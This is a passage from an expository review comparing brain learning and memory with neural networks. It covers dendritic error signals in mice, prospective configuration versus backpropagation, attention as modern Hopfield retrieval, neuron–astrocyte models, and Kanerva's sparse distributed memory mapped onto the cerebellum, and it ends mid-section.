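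Comparing trained networks with brain recordings is unlikely to settle which learning rule the brain uses. Lin and colleagues found that, among networks that performed a decision task well, those trained with their method matched recordings from the prefrontal cortex more closely than those trained with backpropagation. But *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compared four learning rules on one architecture and reported an advantage for untrained networks in V1. Leutenegger found that this kind of advantage depends on details of the analysis. A more direct approach is to look for the error signals in living neurons.

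### Error signals in mouse dendrites

Researchers usually don't know whether a particular neuron should become more or less active to improve an animal's behaviour, so they can't tell what its error signal should look like. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) solved this by deciding for themselves which neurons should become more active and which less. They picked eight or ten pyramidal cells in a mouse's retrosplenial cortex, an area that helps with navigation, and randomly divided them into two groups, P+ and P−. When P+ cells were more active relative to P− cells, a striped pattern on a screen rotated towards a target angle. The mouse got sugar water if the pattern reached the target within 28 seconds. Six mice learned the task over two weeks, mainly by reducing the activity of the P− cells.

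The researchers measured calcium, which rises when a cell is active, both near the cell body and farther up the apical dendrite. The two signals usually rose together, so the researchers checked whether the dendrite's signal was larger or smaller than expected from the cell body's. In P+ cells, it was relatively large when the pattern was moving towards the target and small when it was moving away. P− cells showed the opposite. This difference appeared in all six mice and remained when the researchers included only cells whose bodies were equally active in both situations. If the dendrites had received one general signal about success, both groups would have changed in the same direction.

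In other mice, the researchers used light to activate inhibitory cells that act on the apical dendrites. The opposite signals disappeared and the mice learned poorly. The light also made the pyramidal cells less active overall. The researchers recalibrated the task to allow for this, but the loss of error signals may not be the only reason for the poor learning.

These details come from a January 2025 preprint. *Nature* published the study in February 2026, according to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences. In *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, Scheib, Newman and colleagues also found that apical dendrites and cell bodies represent different information during learning, including corrective signals.

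The mouse experiment is strong evidence that the brain can send individual neurons signals suited to their roles, contrary to an old assumption, but it is much weaker evidence for backpropagation. The dendritic signals followed how fast the error was changing, not the error itself. Francioni and colleagues don't know where the signals come from, whether they pass from one area to the next, or whether they change synapses or only help with the task at that moment. They also think the results could fit target propagation.

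### Activity that settles before weights change

Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) argue in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* that it is a mistake to try to make brain models approximate backpropagation. In backpropagation, the weights change first and the network's activity changes as a result. They propose that in the brain, activity first settles into a pattern that fits the correct answer, and the weights then change to make that pattern more likely next time. They call this prospective configuration. Predictive coding networks work this way unless special conditions are added to make them equivalent to backpropagation.

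Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. Suppose that one hidden unit connects the sight to both expectations and that every weight and activity starts at 1. The sound should now be 0 and the smell should stay at 1. In the table, the step sizes (0.2 for backpropagation and 0.5 for prospective configuration) make the expected sound fall by about the same amount:

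| | Backpropagation | Prospective configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden activity when weights change | 1 | 0.67 |
| New weight from sight to hidden unit | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| New weight from hidden unit to sound | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| New weight from hidden unit to smell | 1 | 1.11 |
| Sound expected next time | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Smell expected next time | 0.80 | 0.93 |

Backpropagation weakens the path from sight to the hidden unit, which also weakens the bear's prediction of smell, even though that prediction was correct. In prospective configuration, the hidden unit's activity falls before any weights change. This makes the prediction of smell too low, and the resulting error strengthens the connection from the hidden unit to smell.

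In simulations by Song and colleagues, prospective configuration learned faster than backpropagation in a 15-layer network. It also forgot less when switching between tasks and did better when learning from one example at a time, as animals do. But the problems were small, and letting the activity settle takes a lot of computation on ordinary hardware. The networks also used symmetric weights, although Song and colleagues argue that these could develop through learning.

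Prospective configuration has also been compared with human behaviour. In one experiment, people moved a stick while a force pushed it off course, in one direction when the background was blue and in the other when it was red. Later, a single trial combined the red background with the push that had gone with blue. This changed how people moved on the next blue trial. A small network using prospective configuration reproduced the effect, because the push partly activated the hidden unit for the blue context. Backpropagation left that unit's connections unchanged. More abstract models had already explained the behaviour by assuming that people infer the context, so the experiment supports the theory without ruling out other explanations.

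The two theories overlap. In a predictive coding network, the weight changes are equivalent to backpropagation during the first few steps of settling and become prospective as the activity nears its final state. Song and colleagues also found a close link between prospective configuration and target propagation, so the signals in the mouse dendrites could fit their theory too. To distinguish the theories, an experiment would have to show whether the cells between input and output settle into their new pattern of activity before their synapses change.

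### Whether backpropagation is better than the brain's rule

Hinton spent decades looking for ways the brain might implement backpropagation. In 2023 he suggested that backpropagation may be a better learning algorithm than the brain's. His main reason was that large language models store far more facts than any person knows, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain.

Song and colleagues consider the brain superior in other ways, because backpropagation needs many more examples and tends to overwrite what a network learned earlier. Both views could be right, since a learning rule that works well for a language model may work badly for a brain. A language model has to fit an enormous amount of text into relatively few connections, while a person has a huge number of connections and comparatively little experience. Knowledge per connection also depends on the training data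 and the architecture, so comparing it between brains and models doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rule.

If Hinton is right, engineers did not converge on the brain's learning rule, and they would have little reason to replace backpropagation with a rule that does worse on their tasks. Networks and brains would then have become similar in vision and language despite learning differently, which would suggest that the similarities come mostly from the data and the tasks. But if the cortex uses an approximation of backpropagation, the convergence would be striking, because the method began as a way to track rounding errors.

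## Attention as a modern Hopfield network

Engineers developed attention, the mechanism that distinguishes transformers from other networks, without a particular brain mechanism in mind. In 2020, however, researchers showed that its formula is almost the same as the retrieval step in a kind of Hopfield network, a model of memory from 1982. Hopfield networks are associative memories, which means they retrieve a stored pattern from a partial or noisy version of it, much as a few notes can bring back a whole song.

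### Hopfield's 1982 network

John Hopfield was a physicist who had turned to biology. He borrowed his mathematics from the physics of magnets, in which many tiny magnets point up or down and influence each other. In his network, each of N neurons has a state σᵢ of +1 (active) or −1 (silent). The connection between two neurons depends on their states in the stored patterns ξ:

Tᵢⱼ = Σ ξᵢ ξⱼ

The sum runs over all the patterns. Two neurons that are usually in the same state get a positive connection, and two that are usually in opposite states get a negative one. Every possible state of the network then has an energy:

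E = −½ Σ σᵢ Tᵢⱼ σⱼ

To retrieve a memory, the network starts from the cue and updates one neuron at a time, setting it to whichever state gives the lower energy. It stops when no single change would lower the energy. Suppose four neurons store the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) and the cue is (1, 1, −1, 1), which has the last neuron wrong. The energy of the cue is −2. Changing the last neuron lowers it to −8, while changing any other neuron would raise it, so the network settles on the stored pattern.

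The network starts to confuse patterns when it stores too many. With N neurons, it can store about 0.14N random patterns if a few neurons in each recalled pattern can be wrong, so 1,000 neurons can store about 140 patterns. Krotov and Hopfield (2020), in *Large Associative Memory Problem in Neurobiology and Machine Learning*, explain why such a network can't do much better. N neurons have at most N² connections between them, a real synapse can store only a few bits, and each pattern takes about N bits to describe. The network can therefore store at most around N patterns, whatever storage method it uses.

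A classical Hopfield network with one neuron for each pixel of a 64 × 64 image could store about 573 images, which is fewer than some kinds of human memory hold. A well-educated Japanese reader recognises 3,000 to 5,000 written characters and can often complete one from a fragment.

### Sharper energy functions

Hopfield's energy depends on the overlap between the current state and each stored pattern. The overlap is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. In a network of 100 neurons, a perfect match has an overlap of 100, while an unrelated pattern typically has an overlap of around 10 or −10. The energy squares these overlaps, so the right pattern counts about 100 times as much as a typical unrelated one, but many unrelated patterns together can still outweigh it.

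Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, replaced the square with a steeper function F:

E = −Σ F(ξ · σ)

If F is the fourth power, a perfect match counts 10,000 times as much as an overlap of 10. They showed that the number of patterns grows with N^(n−1) when F(x) = xⁿ. Demircigil, Heusel and colleagues (2017), in *On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity*, then took F to be the exponential function and proved that capacity grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The table shows roughly how many random patterns a network can store if each one should come back without errors:

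| F(x) | Patterns for N neurons | Patterns for 1,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| x² (Hopfield's network) | N / (2 ln N) | 72 |
| x³ | N² / (6 ln N) | 24,000 |
| x⁴ | N³ / (30 ln N) | 4.8 million |
| eˣ | up to 2^(N/2) | 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ |

A steeper function also lets a network store patterns that have the same energy as wrong ones in Hopfield's original network. Krotov and Hopfield's example is "exclusive or", a rule whose output is 1 when two inputs differ and −1 when they are the same. Three neurons, two for the inputs and one for the output, have to store the four correct combinations. When both inputs are 1, the correct state is (1, 1, −1), which has overlaps of 3, −1, −1 and −1 with the four stored patterns. The wrong state (1, 1, 1) has overlaps of −3, 1, 1 and 1. The squares add up to 12 in both cases, so the original energy is the same for both states. The cubes add up to 24 for the correct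 state and −24 for the wrong one, so with F(x) = x³ the correct state has the lower energy.

A memory is only useful if it can also correct errors in the cue. Demircigil and colleagues say their network corrects almost as many errors as Hopfield's, while "Hopfield Networks is All You Need", the 2020 paper that connected Hopfield networks to attention, says the Demircigil network's tolerance for errors vanishes. Both can be right, because the tolerance depends on how many patterns the network stores. With N neurons, it has no room for error at the maximum of 2^(N/2) patterns, but according to Demircigil's proof, a very large network can correct more errors if it stores fewer patterns. With 10% of the neurons wrong, the limit is about e^(0.18N) patterns, which is still around 10⁸⁰ for 1,000 neurons.

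### From energy to attention

These networks still had neurons with only two states, which don't suit gradient descent. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, therefore designed a version in which the state ξ and the stored patterns are lists of ordinary numbers. (In their notation, ξ is the current state and the stored patterns are the columns of a table X.) The energy is

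E = −lse(β, Xᵀξ) + ½ ξᵀξ + constant

where lse stands for "log-sum-exp":

lse(β, z) = (1/β) log Σ exp(βzᵢ)

Log-sum-exp is a smooth version of the maximum. For the numbers 0.8 and 0.2, it gives 0.80025 when β is 10 and 1.24 when β is 1. The first part of the energy is low when ξ overlaps strongly with at least one stored pattern. The second part keeps ξ from growing without limit.

The retrieval rule follows from the slope of this energy. The slope of lse with respect to each zᵢ is the softmax weight of zᵢ, so the slope of the whole energy is

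∇E = ξ − X softmax(βXᵀξ)

A gradient descent step of size 1 subtracts this slope from ξ. The two copies of ξ cancel, leaving

ξ ← X softmax(βXᵀξ)

The network replaces its state with a weighted average of the stored patterns, with the most weight on those that overlap most with the current state. Ramsauer and colleagues proved that repeating this step brings the energy down to a stable value.

Now let the stored patterns be the keys of a transformer and the state be a query, and set β to 1/√d, where d is the length of a key. For many queries at once, with one query or key per row, the same rule becomes

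softmax(QKᵀ/√d) K

This is the attention formula, except that the last letter should be V, for the values. Ramsauer and colleagues get that formula by multiplying the result by another matrix of learned weights, which makes each value a transformed copy of its key.

### Retrieving one pattern or averaging several

Suppose the network has stored the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the query is (0.8, 0.2). The overlaps are 0.8 and 0.2. If β is 10, softmax gives the first pattern a weight of 0.9975 and the second 0.0025, so the new state is (0.9975, 0.0025). If β is 1, the weights are 0.646 and 0.354. The table shows the first number in the state as the network repeats the update:

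| | Query | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 10 | 0.8 | 0.9975 | 0.99995 | 0.99995 |
| β = 1 | 0.8 | 0.646 | 0.572 | 0.536 |

With a high β, the network retrieves the first pattern almost exactly in one step, but with a low β it drifts towards (0.5, 0.5), the average of the stored patterns. In this example, the change happens at β = 2. In a transformer, β is usually well below 1 (0.125 if the keys have 64 entries), but training can make the queries and keys larger, which sharpens the weights just as raising β would.

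A network with more patterns can also settle on the average of a group of similar ones, which Ramsauer and colleagues call a metastable state. They used this distinction to study BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. For each attention head (one of several attention operations that run in parallel in a layer), they counted how many words made up 90% of the attention weight.

Many heads in the early layers spread this weight over more than half of the words in the text. In the middle layers, some heads averaged over large groups of words, while others concentrated on at most 1/32 of the words. Heads in the last layers mostly fell in between. So BERT's attention mainly works by averaging. Hopfield designed his network to retrieve a single item, which seems to be less common in BERT.

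The new network's capacity also grows exponentially, this time with the length of the patterns, but the capacity that the proof guarantees can still be small. In one of the settings that Ramsauer and colleagues give, where each pattern has 75 numbers, their formula guarantees that the network can store only about 11 patterns, though the true capacity may be much higher.

### How far the equivalence goes

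The equivalence is mathematically correct, but it applies to a simpler operation than the attention in most transformers. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) states it for a single attention head that uses its inputs directly as queries, keys and values.

A Hopfield network returns a cleaned-up version of its cue, but the separate learned tables in real transformers let attention return something quite different. For example, a pronoun's query might match the key of the name it refers to, and the value might describe that person's sex or profession. Associative memories can also link one pattern to another, as people link a face to a name. When the output isn't a better version of the query, there is no reason to feed it back in and repeat the step.

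Transformers don't repeat the update. Each layer applies attention once, adds the result to its input, and passes the sum through other operations to the next layer, which has different keys. Ramsauer and colleagues proved that one update is enough to retrieve a pattern that is clearly different from the others. But when a head averages over many words, one update may leave the state far from any minimum, as in the example with β = 1.

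Hopfield networks and transformers also differ in what they store. A Hopfield network's connections hold memories that last after the cue has gone. A transformer calculates its keys from the text it is currently processing, so they are more like notes on that text than lasting memories. What it learned in training is in its weights. The same distinction appears in *Energy Transformer*, a 2023 design by Benjamin Hoover and colleagues that carries out attention and a second memory operation as descent on one energy function. *Dense Associative Memories with Analog Circuits* (2025) describes the two parts as separate associative memories, one for the words of the current text and one for patterns learned in training.

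The match is also less impressive mathematically, because softmax is always the gradient of log-sum-exp, so a softmax average that uses the same patterns as keys and values will always have an energy function like this one. Krotov and Hopfield point out that Ramsauer and colleagues reached their energy partly by guesswork, taking a logarithm of the earlier energy and adding a term to keep it finite. Krotov and Hopfield then derived the same rule from a more general theory, which makes the connection with earlier Hopfield networks clearer.

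The history also weakens the case for independence. Ramsauer and colleagues trace the transformer partly to memory networks, which engineers proposed in 2014. These networks retrieved the stored item that overlapped most with a query. A later version replaced this hard choice with softmax so that gradient descent could train the network. Engineers were therefore already trying to build a memory that could be searched by content, as Hopfield had, though they don't seem to have copied his energy function.

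### Using the connection to change transformers

If attention is a step of memory retrieval, researchers should be able to use the theory to improve it. Ramsauer and colleagues built new network layers from their rule and tested them on tasks where a memory might help. In one task, the network used about 300,000 immune-cell sequences per person to predict whether the person had a particular immune status. It scored 0.832, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.825 for an older method. On 75 small data sets, their approach had the best average rank, but its lead over the next three methods was not statistically significant.

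More recent work changes the transformer itself:

- *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) starts from a more general Hopfield network that has an extra set of hidden states. Ordinary attention is the special case in which these states adjust instantly. Keeping them lets one layer pass its attention scores on to the next, which the researchers report improves the attention weights.
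- *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026) treats the layers of a standard transformer, including the parts that don't use attention, as steps that lower an energy. The researchers used this to improve models of text. For one part of their energy, however, they say that the link with memory is unclear, and so are the guarantees about convergence and capacity.
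- *Stochastic Attention via Langevin Dynamics on the Modern Hopfield Energy* (2026) adds random noise to the descent. The state then moves around the low-energy regions instead of settling in one place, which turns a method for retrieving patterns into one for generating new ones. This needs no training, because the slope of the energy is already known.

Softmax gives every stored pattern a weight above zero, so the result always includes a little of each one. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* replaces softmax with functions that can give a weight of exactly zero, and shows that this makes exact retrieval possible without losing the exponential capacity.

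These results show that the energy function is useful to engineers, but none of them compares a network with brain recordings. Al Mubasher and Awad call the link between modern Hopfield networks and the cortex a "functional analogy", meaning that both do a similar job without sharing a specific biological mechanism. They find no biological basis for learning when the network is trained with backpropagation, as transformers are.

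### What neurons would need

Hopfield's original network needed only connections between pairs of neurons, which is roughly what synapses are. Steeper energy functions need more. If F is the cube, the connections have the form

Tᵢⱼₖ = Σ ξᵢ ξⱼ ξₖ

so each one joins three neurons. The exponential function needs connections among any number of neurons at once, and brains have no obvious equivalent.

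Krotov and Hopfield's solution was to add hidden neurons. One group of neurons, v, represents the features of a pattern, and another group, h, contains one neuron for each memory. Retrieval then takes two steps:

h_μ = Σ ξ_μᵢ vᵢ

vᵢ ← Σ ξ_μᵢ softmax(h)_μ

Each memory neuron adds up its input from the feature neurons, which gives the overlap between its memory and the current state. Softmax then boosts the most active memory neurons relative to the rest, and these send their patterns back to the feature neurons. Every connection joins just two neurons, but the two steps are the same as Ramsauer and colleagues' update rule.

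The added memory neurons also explain the enormous capacity, because they and their synapses store the memories. The feature neurons store no more information than before. A network with a million memories needs at least a million memory neurons, so storing the 10¹⁵⁰ patterns in the table would take far more neurons than any brain could hold.

Krotov and Hopfield considered their network biologically plausible if no connection joined three or more neurons, and they acknowledged that other parts of it are unrealistic. Like backpropagation, it relies on symmetric weights, in this case between feature neurons and memory neurons. They say the network could do without this symmetry but would be harder to analyse. Softmax also requires each memory neuron to respond to the total activity of all the others. Neuroscientists have found something similar in divisive normalization, in which the activity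 of a group of neurons scales down the response of each one.

Krotov and Hopfield suggested, as one possible interpretation, that the two groups might correspond to cells in the hippocampus. Researchers still don't know how the brain implements associative memory. *Storing overlapping associative memories on latent manifolds in low-rank spiking networks* (2024) notes that there was no established way to store many overlapping memories even in simulated networks whose neurons communicate by spikes, as real neurons do. The 2020 result is a match between a model from engineering and one from physics applied to neurobiology. Whether attention also resembles the brain depends on whether the brain works like a Hopfield network.

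### Attention with astrocytes

In another proposal, part of the computation is done by astrocytes, a type of brain cell that isn't a neuron. Astrocytes have many fine branches, called processes, that wrap around synapses. They detect the chemicals that neurons release, respond with a rise in calcium, and can then strengthen or weaken the synapse. One human astrocyte can cover between 270,000 and 2 million synapses, so it could in principle combine information from neurons that aren't connected to each other.

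*Building transformers from neurons and astrocytes* (Kozachkov, Kastanenka and Krotov, 2023) describes a network of neurons and one astrocyte that approximates attention. Attention is hard to explain biologically because it compares words that arrive at different times, and because softmax divides each weight by a total that depends on all the words. To handle words that arrive at different times, the network alternates between writing and reading.

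While writing, it receives words one at a time. Neurons turn each key k into a pattern of activity φ(k), and the synapses H change in proportion to the activity on either side of them:

H = Σ vⱼ φ(kⱼ)ᵀ

Here vⱼ is the value that belongs to key kⱼ. At the same time, the connections from neurons to the astrocyte add up the patterns φ(kⱼ). While reading, the network receives a query q, and its output is

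output = H φ(q) / p, where p = Σ φ(kⱼ) · φ(q)

The astrocyte's calcium level is p, and it divides the strength of every synapse by p. φ has to make φ(k) · φ(q) approximately equal to exp(k · q), which random connections followed by a cosine or an exponential can do. If exp(k · q) is 3 for the first word and 1 for the second, the synapses produce 3v₁ + v₂ and the calcium level is 4. The output is then 0.75v₁ + 0.25v₂, with the same weights that softmax would give.

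Several of the ingredients exist in the brain, including calcium signals that spread between nearby astrocyte processes, but the combination is hypothetical. The network needs a signal to switch it between writing and reading, and the researchers suggest this could be a chemical such as acetylcholine. They also worked out a way to do the same thing without astrocytes, though they consider it less natural. Speed could also be a problem, since astrocytes take anywhere from a few hundred milliseconds to minutes to respond. The slower responses couldn't keep up with speech if attention had to run once for every word.

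Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov (2025), in *Neuron–astrocyte associative memory*, proposed that astrocytes themselves store memories. In this model, calcium flows between the processes of an astrocyte, and the strength of each flow depends on what the network has learned. A process at the synapse between neurons i and j can therefore affect the synapse between neurons k and l. This lets four neurons interact, as in a dense associative memory with F(x) = x⁴, although each synapse connects only two. The number of memories grows with N³.

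The network has about N² synapses and N² processes, so the number of memories per unit grows with N, while in the version with hidden neurons it stays constant. But this comparison leaves out the connections between processes, which store the memories. The researchers estimate that storing K memories takes about K/N connections per process. A network of 1,000 neurons would need about 100 connections per process to store 100,000 memories, and about a million per process to store on the order of N³ memories. Both models need roughly N adjustable connections per memory. Astrocytes therefore offer room for a very large number of connections, if they really have that many, but don't make each connection more efficient.

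The 2023 preprint of *Neuron-Astrocyte Associative Memory* includes two simulations. In the first, the network stored 25 small photographs and retrieved the four shown in the paper. In the second, a version without the symmetric connections that the theory assumes learned, through backpropagation, to fill in pictures with roughly 40% of their pixels missing. This makes the symmetry look less essential, but backpropagation may itself be biologically unrealistic.

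There is better evidence that astrocytes are involved in memory than that they use this particular mechanism. *Astrocyte-Mediated Plasticity*, a review of experimental work, reports that networks of the finest astrocyte branches seem to combine activity from many synapses. In the model, those branches also hold specific memories. Kozachkov and colleagues propose testing this by blocking the spread of calcium inside astrocytes, which should make recall much worse if they are right. But astrocytes also regulate blood flow and the strength of synapses, so blocking calcium might impair recall for other reasons. A more convincing experiment would change the calcium flows that supposedly hold one memory and leave the animal's other memories intact.

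## Attention as sparse distributed memory, and the cerebellum

Attention resembles retrieval in Hopfield networks, but it also approximates sparse distributed memory, a model that Pentti Kanerva published in a 1988 book. Unlike Hopfield networks, Kanerva's model has no energy function or symmetric weights, and its parts correspond fairly well to the cells of the cerebellum. If the model is close enough to both attention and the cerebellum, then attention resembles a particular brain circuit, which doesn't follow from the Hopfield result alone.

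### How the memory stores and retrieves

Kanerva developed sparse distributed memory while trying to explain human long-term memory. *Sparse Distributed Memory and Related Models* (Kanerva, 1993) traces the model to the idea that distances between concepts in the mind correspond to distances between points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. In the standard version, each point is a string of 1,000 bits, and the distance between two points is the number of positions at which their strings differ, called the Hamming distance. Two random strings differ at about 500 positions, almost always between 450 and 550. A copy of a string with 100 wrong bits is therefore still much closer to the original than to any unrelated string.

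An ordinary computer memory has a storage location for every address. No memory could have one for each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so Kanerva's has a million locations at random addresses. It works in three steps:

1. An address activates every location within a Hamming distance of 451 bits. About one address in a thousand lies that close, so about 1,000 of the million locations become active.
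2. Each location has a row of counters, one for each bit of a stored word. To write a word, the memory adds 1 to the counters of every active location where the word has a 1, and subtracts 1 where it has a 0.
3. To read, the memory adds up the counters of all the active locations, position by position. It outputs a 1 where the total is positive and a 0 elsewhere.

Each location ends up holding many words added together, but the right one can still be recovered. Suppose the memory has stored 10,000 random words. Reading at the exact address of one of them collects about 1,072 copies of that word and about 11,000 copies of the others, roughly one for each other word. The other words mostly cancel out, because their bits are 1 as often as 0. According to a noise formula in *An Alternative Design for a Sparse Distributed Memory* (Jaeckel, 1989), they typically change each total by about 156,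 which is rarely enough to reverse a bit.

With 100 wrong bits in the cue, the memory collects only about 286 copies of the right word, and about 3% of the output bits are wrong. If each word is its own address, the memory can use this output as a new cue, and a second reading removes almost all the errors. Kanerva put the limit for this kind of recovery at around 200 wrong bits in the original cue.

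In *A Cerebellar-Model Associative Memory as a Generalized Random-Access Memory*, Kanerva (1989) stored nine copies of a 256-bit picture of a circle, each with 20% of its bits changed at random, and used a tenth noisy copy as the cue. After two readings, the memory returned an almost perfect circle, though he had stored only noisy ones.

A stored word can also differ from its address. Kanerva stored a series of Roman numerals by using each one as the address of the next, so that III retrieved IV and IV retrieved V. This makes sparse distributed memory a closer match to attention than a basic Hopfield network is, because its addresses can work like keys and its stored words like values.

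### From overlapping spheres to softmax

The addresses within 451 bits of a given address form a kind of sphere. Writing puts a copy of the word in every location inside the sphere around its address, and reading collects everything inside the sphere around the cue. Reading therefore collects one copy of a word for each location that the two spheres share. In a tiny example of Kanerva's with two stored patterns, the cue's sphere shared three locations with the second pattern's sphere and one with the first's, so the second pattern outweighed the first in the totals and was the output.

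Bricken and Pehlevan (2021), in *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*, calculated the expected overlap for the standard memory. The last column of the table shows an exponential curve that passes through their values at 50 and 200 bits:

| Bits that differ | Locations in both spheres | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,072 | 794 |
| 50 | 477 | 477 |
| 100 | 286 | 287 |
| 150 | 174 | 172 |
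| 200 | 103 | 103 |
| 300 | 32 | 37 |
| 400 | 7.6 | 13 |
| 500 | 1.1 | 4.9 |

Between 50 and 200 bits, the overlap shrinks by about 40% with every further 50 bits, as on an exponential curve. It shrinks at a faster rate over the first few bits, and at an increasingly fast rate beyond 200.

To see why, consider a random location. It differs from any address at about 500 bits, so it has to beat chance by 49 bits to fall within the radius of 451. If two addresses differ at d bits, a location can't agree with both of them on those bits, and a location in both spheres usually splits them about evenly. It has to gain its 49 bits on the other 1,000 − d, which becomes less likely as d grows. With n as the number of bits and r as the radius, the normal approximation to coin tossing makes the overlap roughly proportional to

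exp(−(n − 2r)² / 2(n − d)) ≈ constant × exp(−(n − 2r)² d / 2n²)

The second form is exponential in d, but it holds only when d is much smaller than n. Bricken and Pehlevan claim only "moderate success" for this derivation. For the standard memory, it gives a curve about half as steep as the one in the table. Calculating the overlap exactly gives better evidence that it is nearly exponential.

The last step connects bits with the continuous numbers in a transformer. If a query q and a key k both have length 1, their dot product lies between −1 and 1, and Bricken and Pehlevan match it to a Hamming distance:

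d = (n/2)(1 − q·k)

Identical vectors have a distance of 0, and vectors at right angles have a distance of n/2, like two random strings. The overlap is then approximately a constant times exp(β q·k), where β depends on the radius. Dividing each overlap by the sum of the overlaps gives softmax.

For the standard memory, β is about 5. Suppose a cue differs from one stored address in 100 bits and from another in 200, giving dot products of 0.8 and 0.6. The overlaps are then 286 and 103, which give weights of 0.73 and 0.27 to the two stored words. Softmax with β = 5.1 gives the same weights.

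Kanerva's memory avoids one of the difficulties with softmax in the brain. The memory neurons in Krotov and Hopfield's network have to compute softmax among themselves, whereas each location in Kanerva's memory is either active or inactive, and the exponential comes from counting the active locations that two addresses share. Kanerva's memory also doesn't have to divide by a total, because only the sign of each sum affects the output.

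### The test in GPT-2

The approximation requires queries and keys to have the same length and β to correspond to a sensible radius. Ordinary transformers don't quite meet the first condition, because they use layer normalization, which puts vectors on a similar scale but still lets the dot product exceed 1.

For the second condition, Bricken and Pehlevan worked out sensible radii for 64-bit addresses, since transformers often use keys with 64 entries. With 1,024 random patterns, a radius of 5 bits stores the most patterns, 11 gives the most reliable reading from a perfect cue, and 15 tolerates the most noise in the cue.

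They then looked at translation models that other researchers had built with Query-Key Normalization, which gives queries and keys the same length and learns β. The learned values of β lay between 10 and 25, within the range that these three radii cover.

GPT-2 uses a fixed β and vectors of any length, so Bricken and Pehlevan tested it indirectly. With vectors of length 1, the softmax input can never exceed β, so they ran eight texts through the 117-million- and 774-million-parameter versions of GPT-2 and treated the largest input in each attention head as its "effective" β. The values ranged from 3 to 71, and almost all were between 3 and 12. These are lower bounds, because other texts might have produced larger inputs. Most were below the translation models' β values, which would mean larger radii.

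According to the paper's abstract, GPT-2 satisfies the conditions. That seems too strong, because GPT-2 doesn't normalise its queries and keys in the required way, and β had to be inferred. The test was also easy to pass, since a wide range of β values corresponds to some radius. The three reference radii assume random patterns, but the keys of a trained transformer aren't random.

Bricken and Pehlevan's theory also explains Query-Key Normalization. They present this as a prediction, but the method's inventors had published it the year before. Its benefits were modest on the small data sets where researchers had tried it. When Bricken and Pehlevan normalised the values as well, in a GPT-2 model they trained themselves, performance stayed virtually the same.

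Their simulations are more convincing. They stored 1,024 random patterns and tried to retrieve them from noisy cues, making 15,360 attempts at each noise level. Softmax with a fitted β retrieved the patterns about as well as the exact overlaps did over almost the whole range of radii and noise. But random locations worked badly for handwritten digits and photographs, which occupy a small part of the space of possible images. Retrieval improved once a network had learned to spread the images out.

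The approximation fails for distant patterns. Two spheres of radius r can't overlap if their centres are more than 2r apart, but softmax gives every pattern some weight. In the table, the exponential estimate for an unrelated pattern is more than four times the true overlap. Bricken and Pehlevan argue that such patterns have almost no influence in a memory of the size that attention uses, which is true in their calculations with 64 bits.

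That calculation, however, assumes a storage location at every one of the 2⁶⁴ addresses, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ locations. With far fewer locations, many overlaps contain only a few or none, and retrieval can fail. The human cerebellum has only tens of billions of granule cells, which would serve as the locations.

Kanerva's memory also receives its addresses and words from outside, so it doesn't explain how a transformer learns useful keys and values for its higher layers. Bricken and Pehlevan leave this problem open.

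### The cerebellar circuit

The cortex of the cerebellum has an unusually regular structure. Mossy fibres bring in signals from much of the brain and connect to granule cells. Each granule cell sends out a long, thin parallel fibre, which passes through the branches of many Purkinje cells. The Purkinje cells provide the only output. They also receive a second input from climbing fibres, which come from the brainstem and wrap around them. Kanerva matched these parts to his model as follows:

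| Cerebellum | Sparse distributed memory |
|---|---|
| Mossy fibres | The address |
| Granule cells | The storage locations |
| Synapses between parallel fibres and Purkinje cells | The counters |
| Climbing fibres | The word to write |
| Purkinje cells | The totals and the output |

The pairing of climbing fibres with Purkinje cells is the most distinctive match. To write a word, the model has to deliver each bit to all the counters for that bit's position, and a climbing fibre could do this because it wraps around the matching output cell. The numbers are also plausible, since the model has far more locations than address bits. A cat's cerebellum has several million mossy fibres, billions of granule cells and about a million Purkinje cells, each with around 100,000 parallel fibres passing through its branches.

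Kanerva reports that he noticed the resemblance only after finishing the model. If so, he arrived at something like a brain circuit by thinking about memory in the abstract, and the engineers who later developed attention for translation arrived at something similar. But David Marr in 1969 and James Albus in 1971 had already proposed, starting from its anatomy, that the cerebellum is an associative memory. Kanerva's model therefore supports an existing theory more than it provides a new one.

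Insects may have a similar circuit. In the fruit fly's mushroom body, a centre for learning about smells, Kenyon cells would correspond to granule cells, output neurons to Purkinje cells, and dopamine neurons to climbing fibres. Bricken and Pehlevan see this as another reason to take the cerebellar match seriously.

### What doesn't fit

In the standard model, every location compares its address with all 1,000 bits of the cue. A real granule cell receives input from only three to five mossy fibres, so it can't measure the distance between two long addresses.

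Jaeckel's alternative design needs far fewer connections. Each location checks ten of the 1,000 bits and becomes active if all ten have the right values, which happens for one address in 1,024. Two addresses share 583 active locations when they are 50 bits apart, 339 at 100 bits and 191 at 150, so the overlap still falls almost exponentially with distance. Sparse connections alone would not rule out weights like those of attention.

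But Jaeckel's locations also require certain bits to be 0, while a granule cell fires when most or all of its inputs are active. Kanerva thinks granule cells are closer to another of Jaeckel's designs, in which each location has three inputs and responds when all three are 1. The number of locations that two addresses both activate then grows roughly with the cube of the number of active fibres they share. If 100 of 1,000 fibres are active at a time, two addresses that share 50 active fibres each activate about 12% of the other's locations. Two unrelated addresses share about 10 active fibres, and each activates less than 0.1% of the other's locations.

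This could work well as a memory, but its weights grow as a power of the similarity, as in Krotov and Hopfield's earlier networks, whereas softmax weights grow exponentially. Different versions of Kanerva's model therefore best fit attention and the cerebellum.

Several other parts of the mapping are in dispute:
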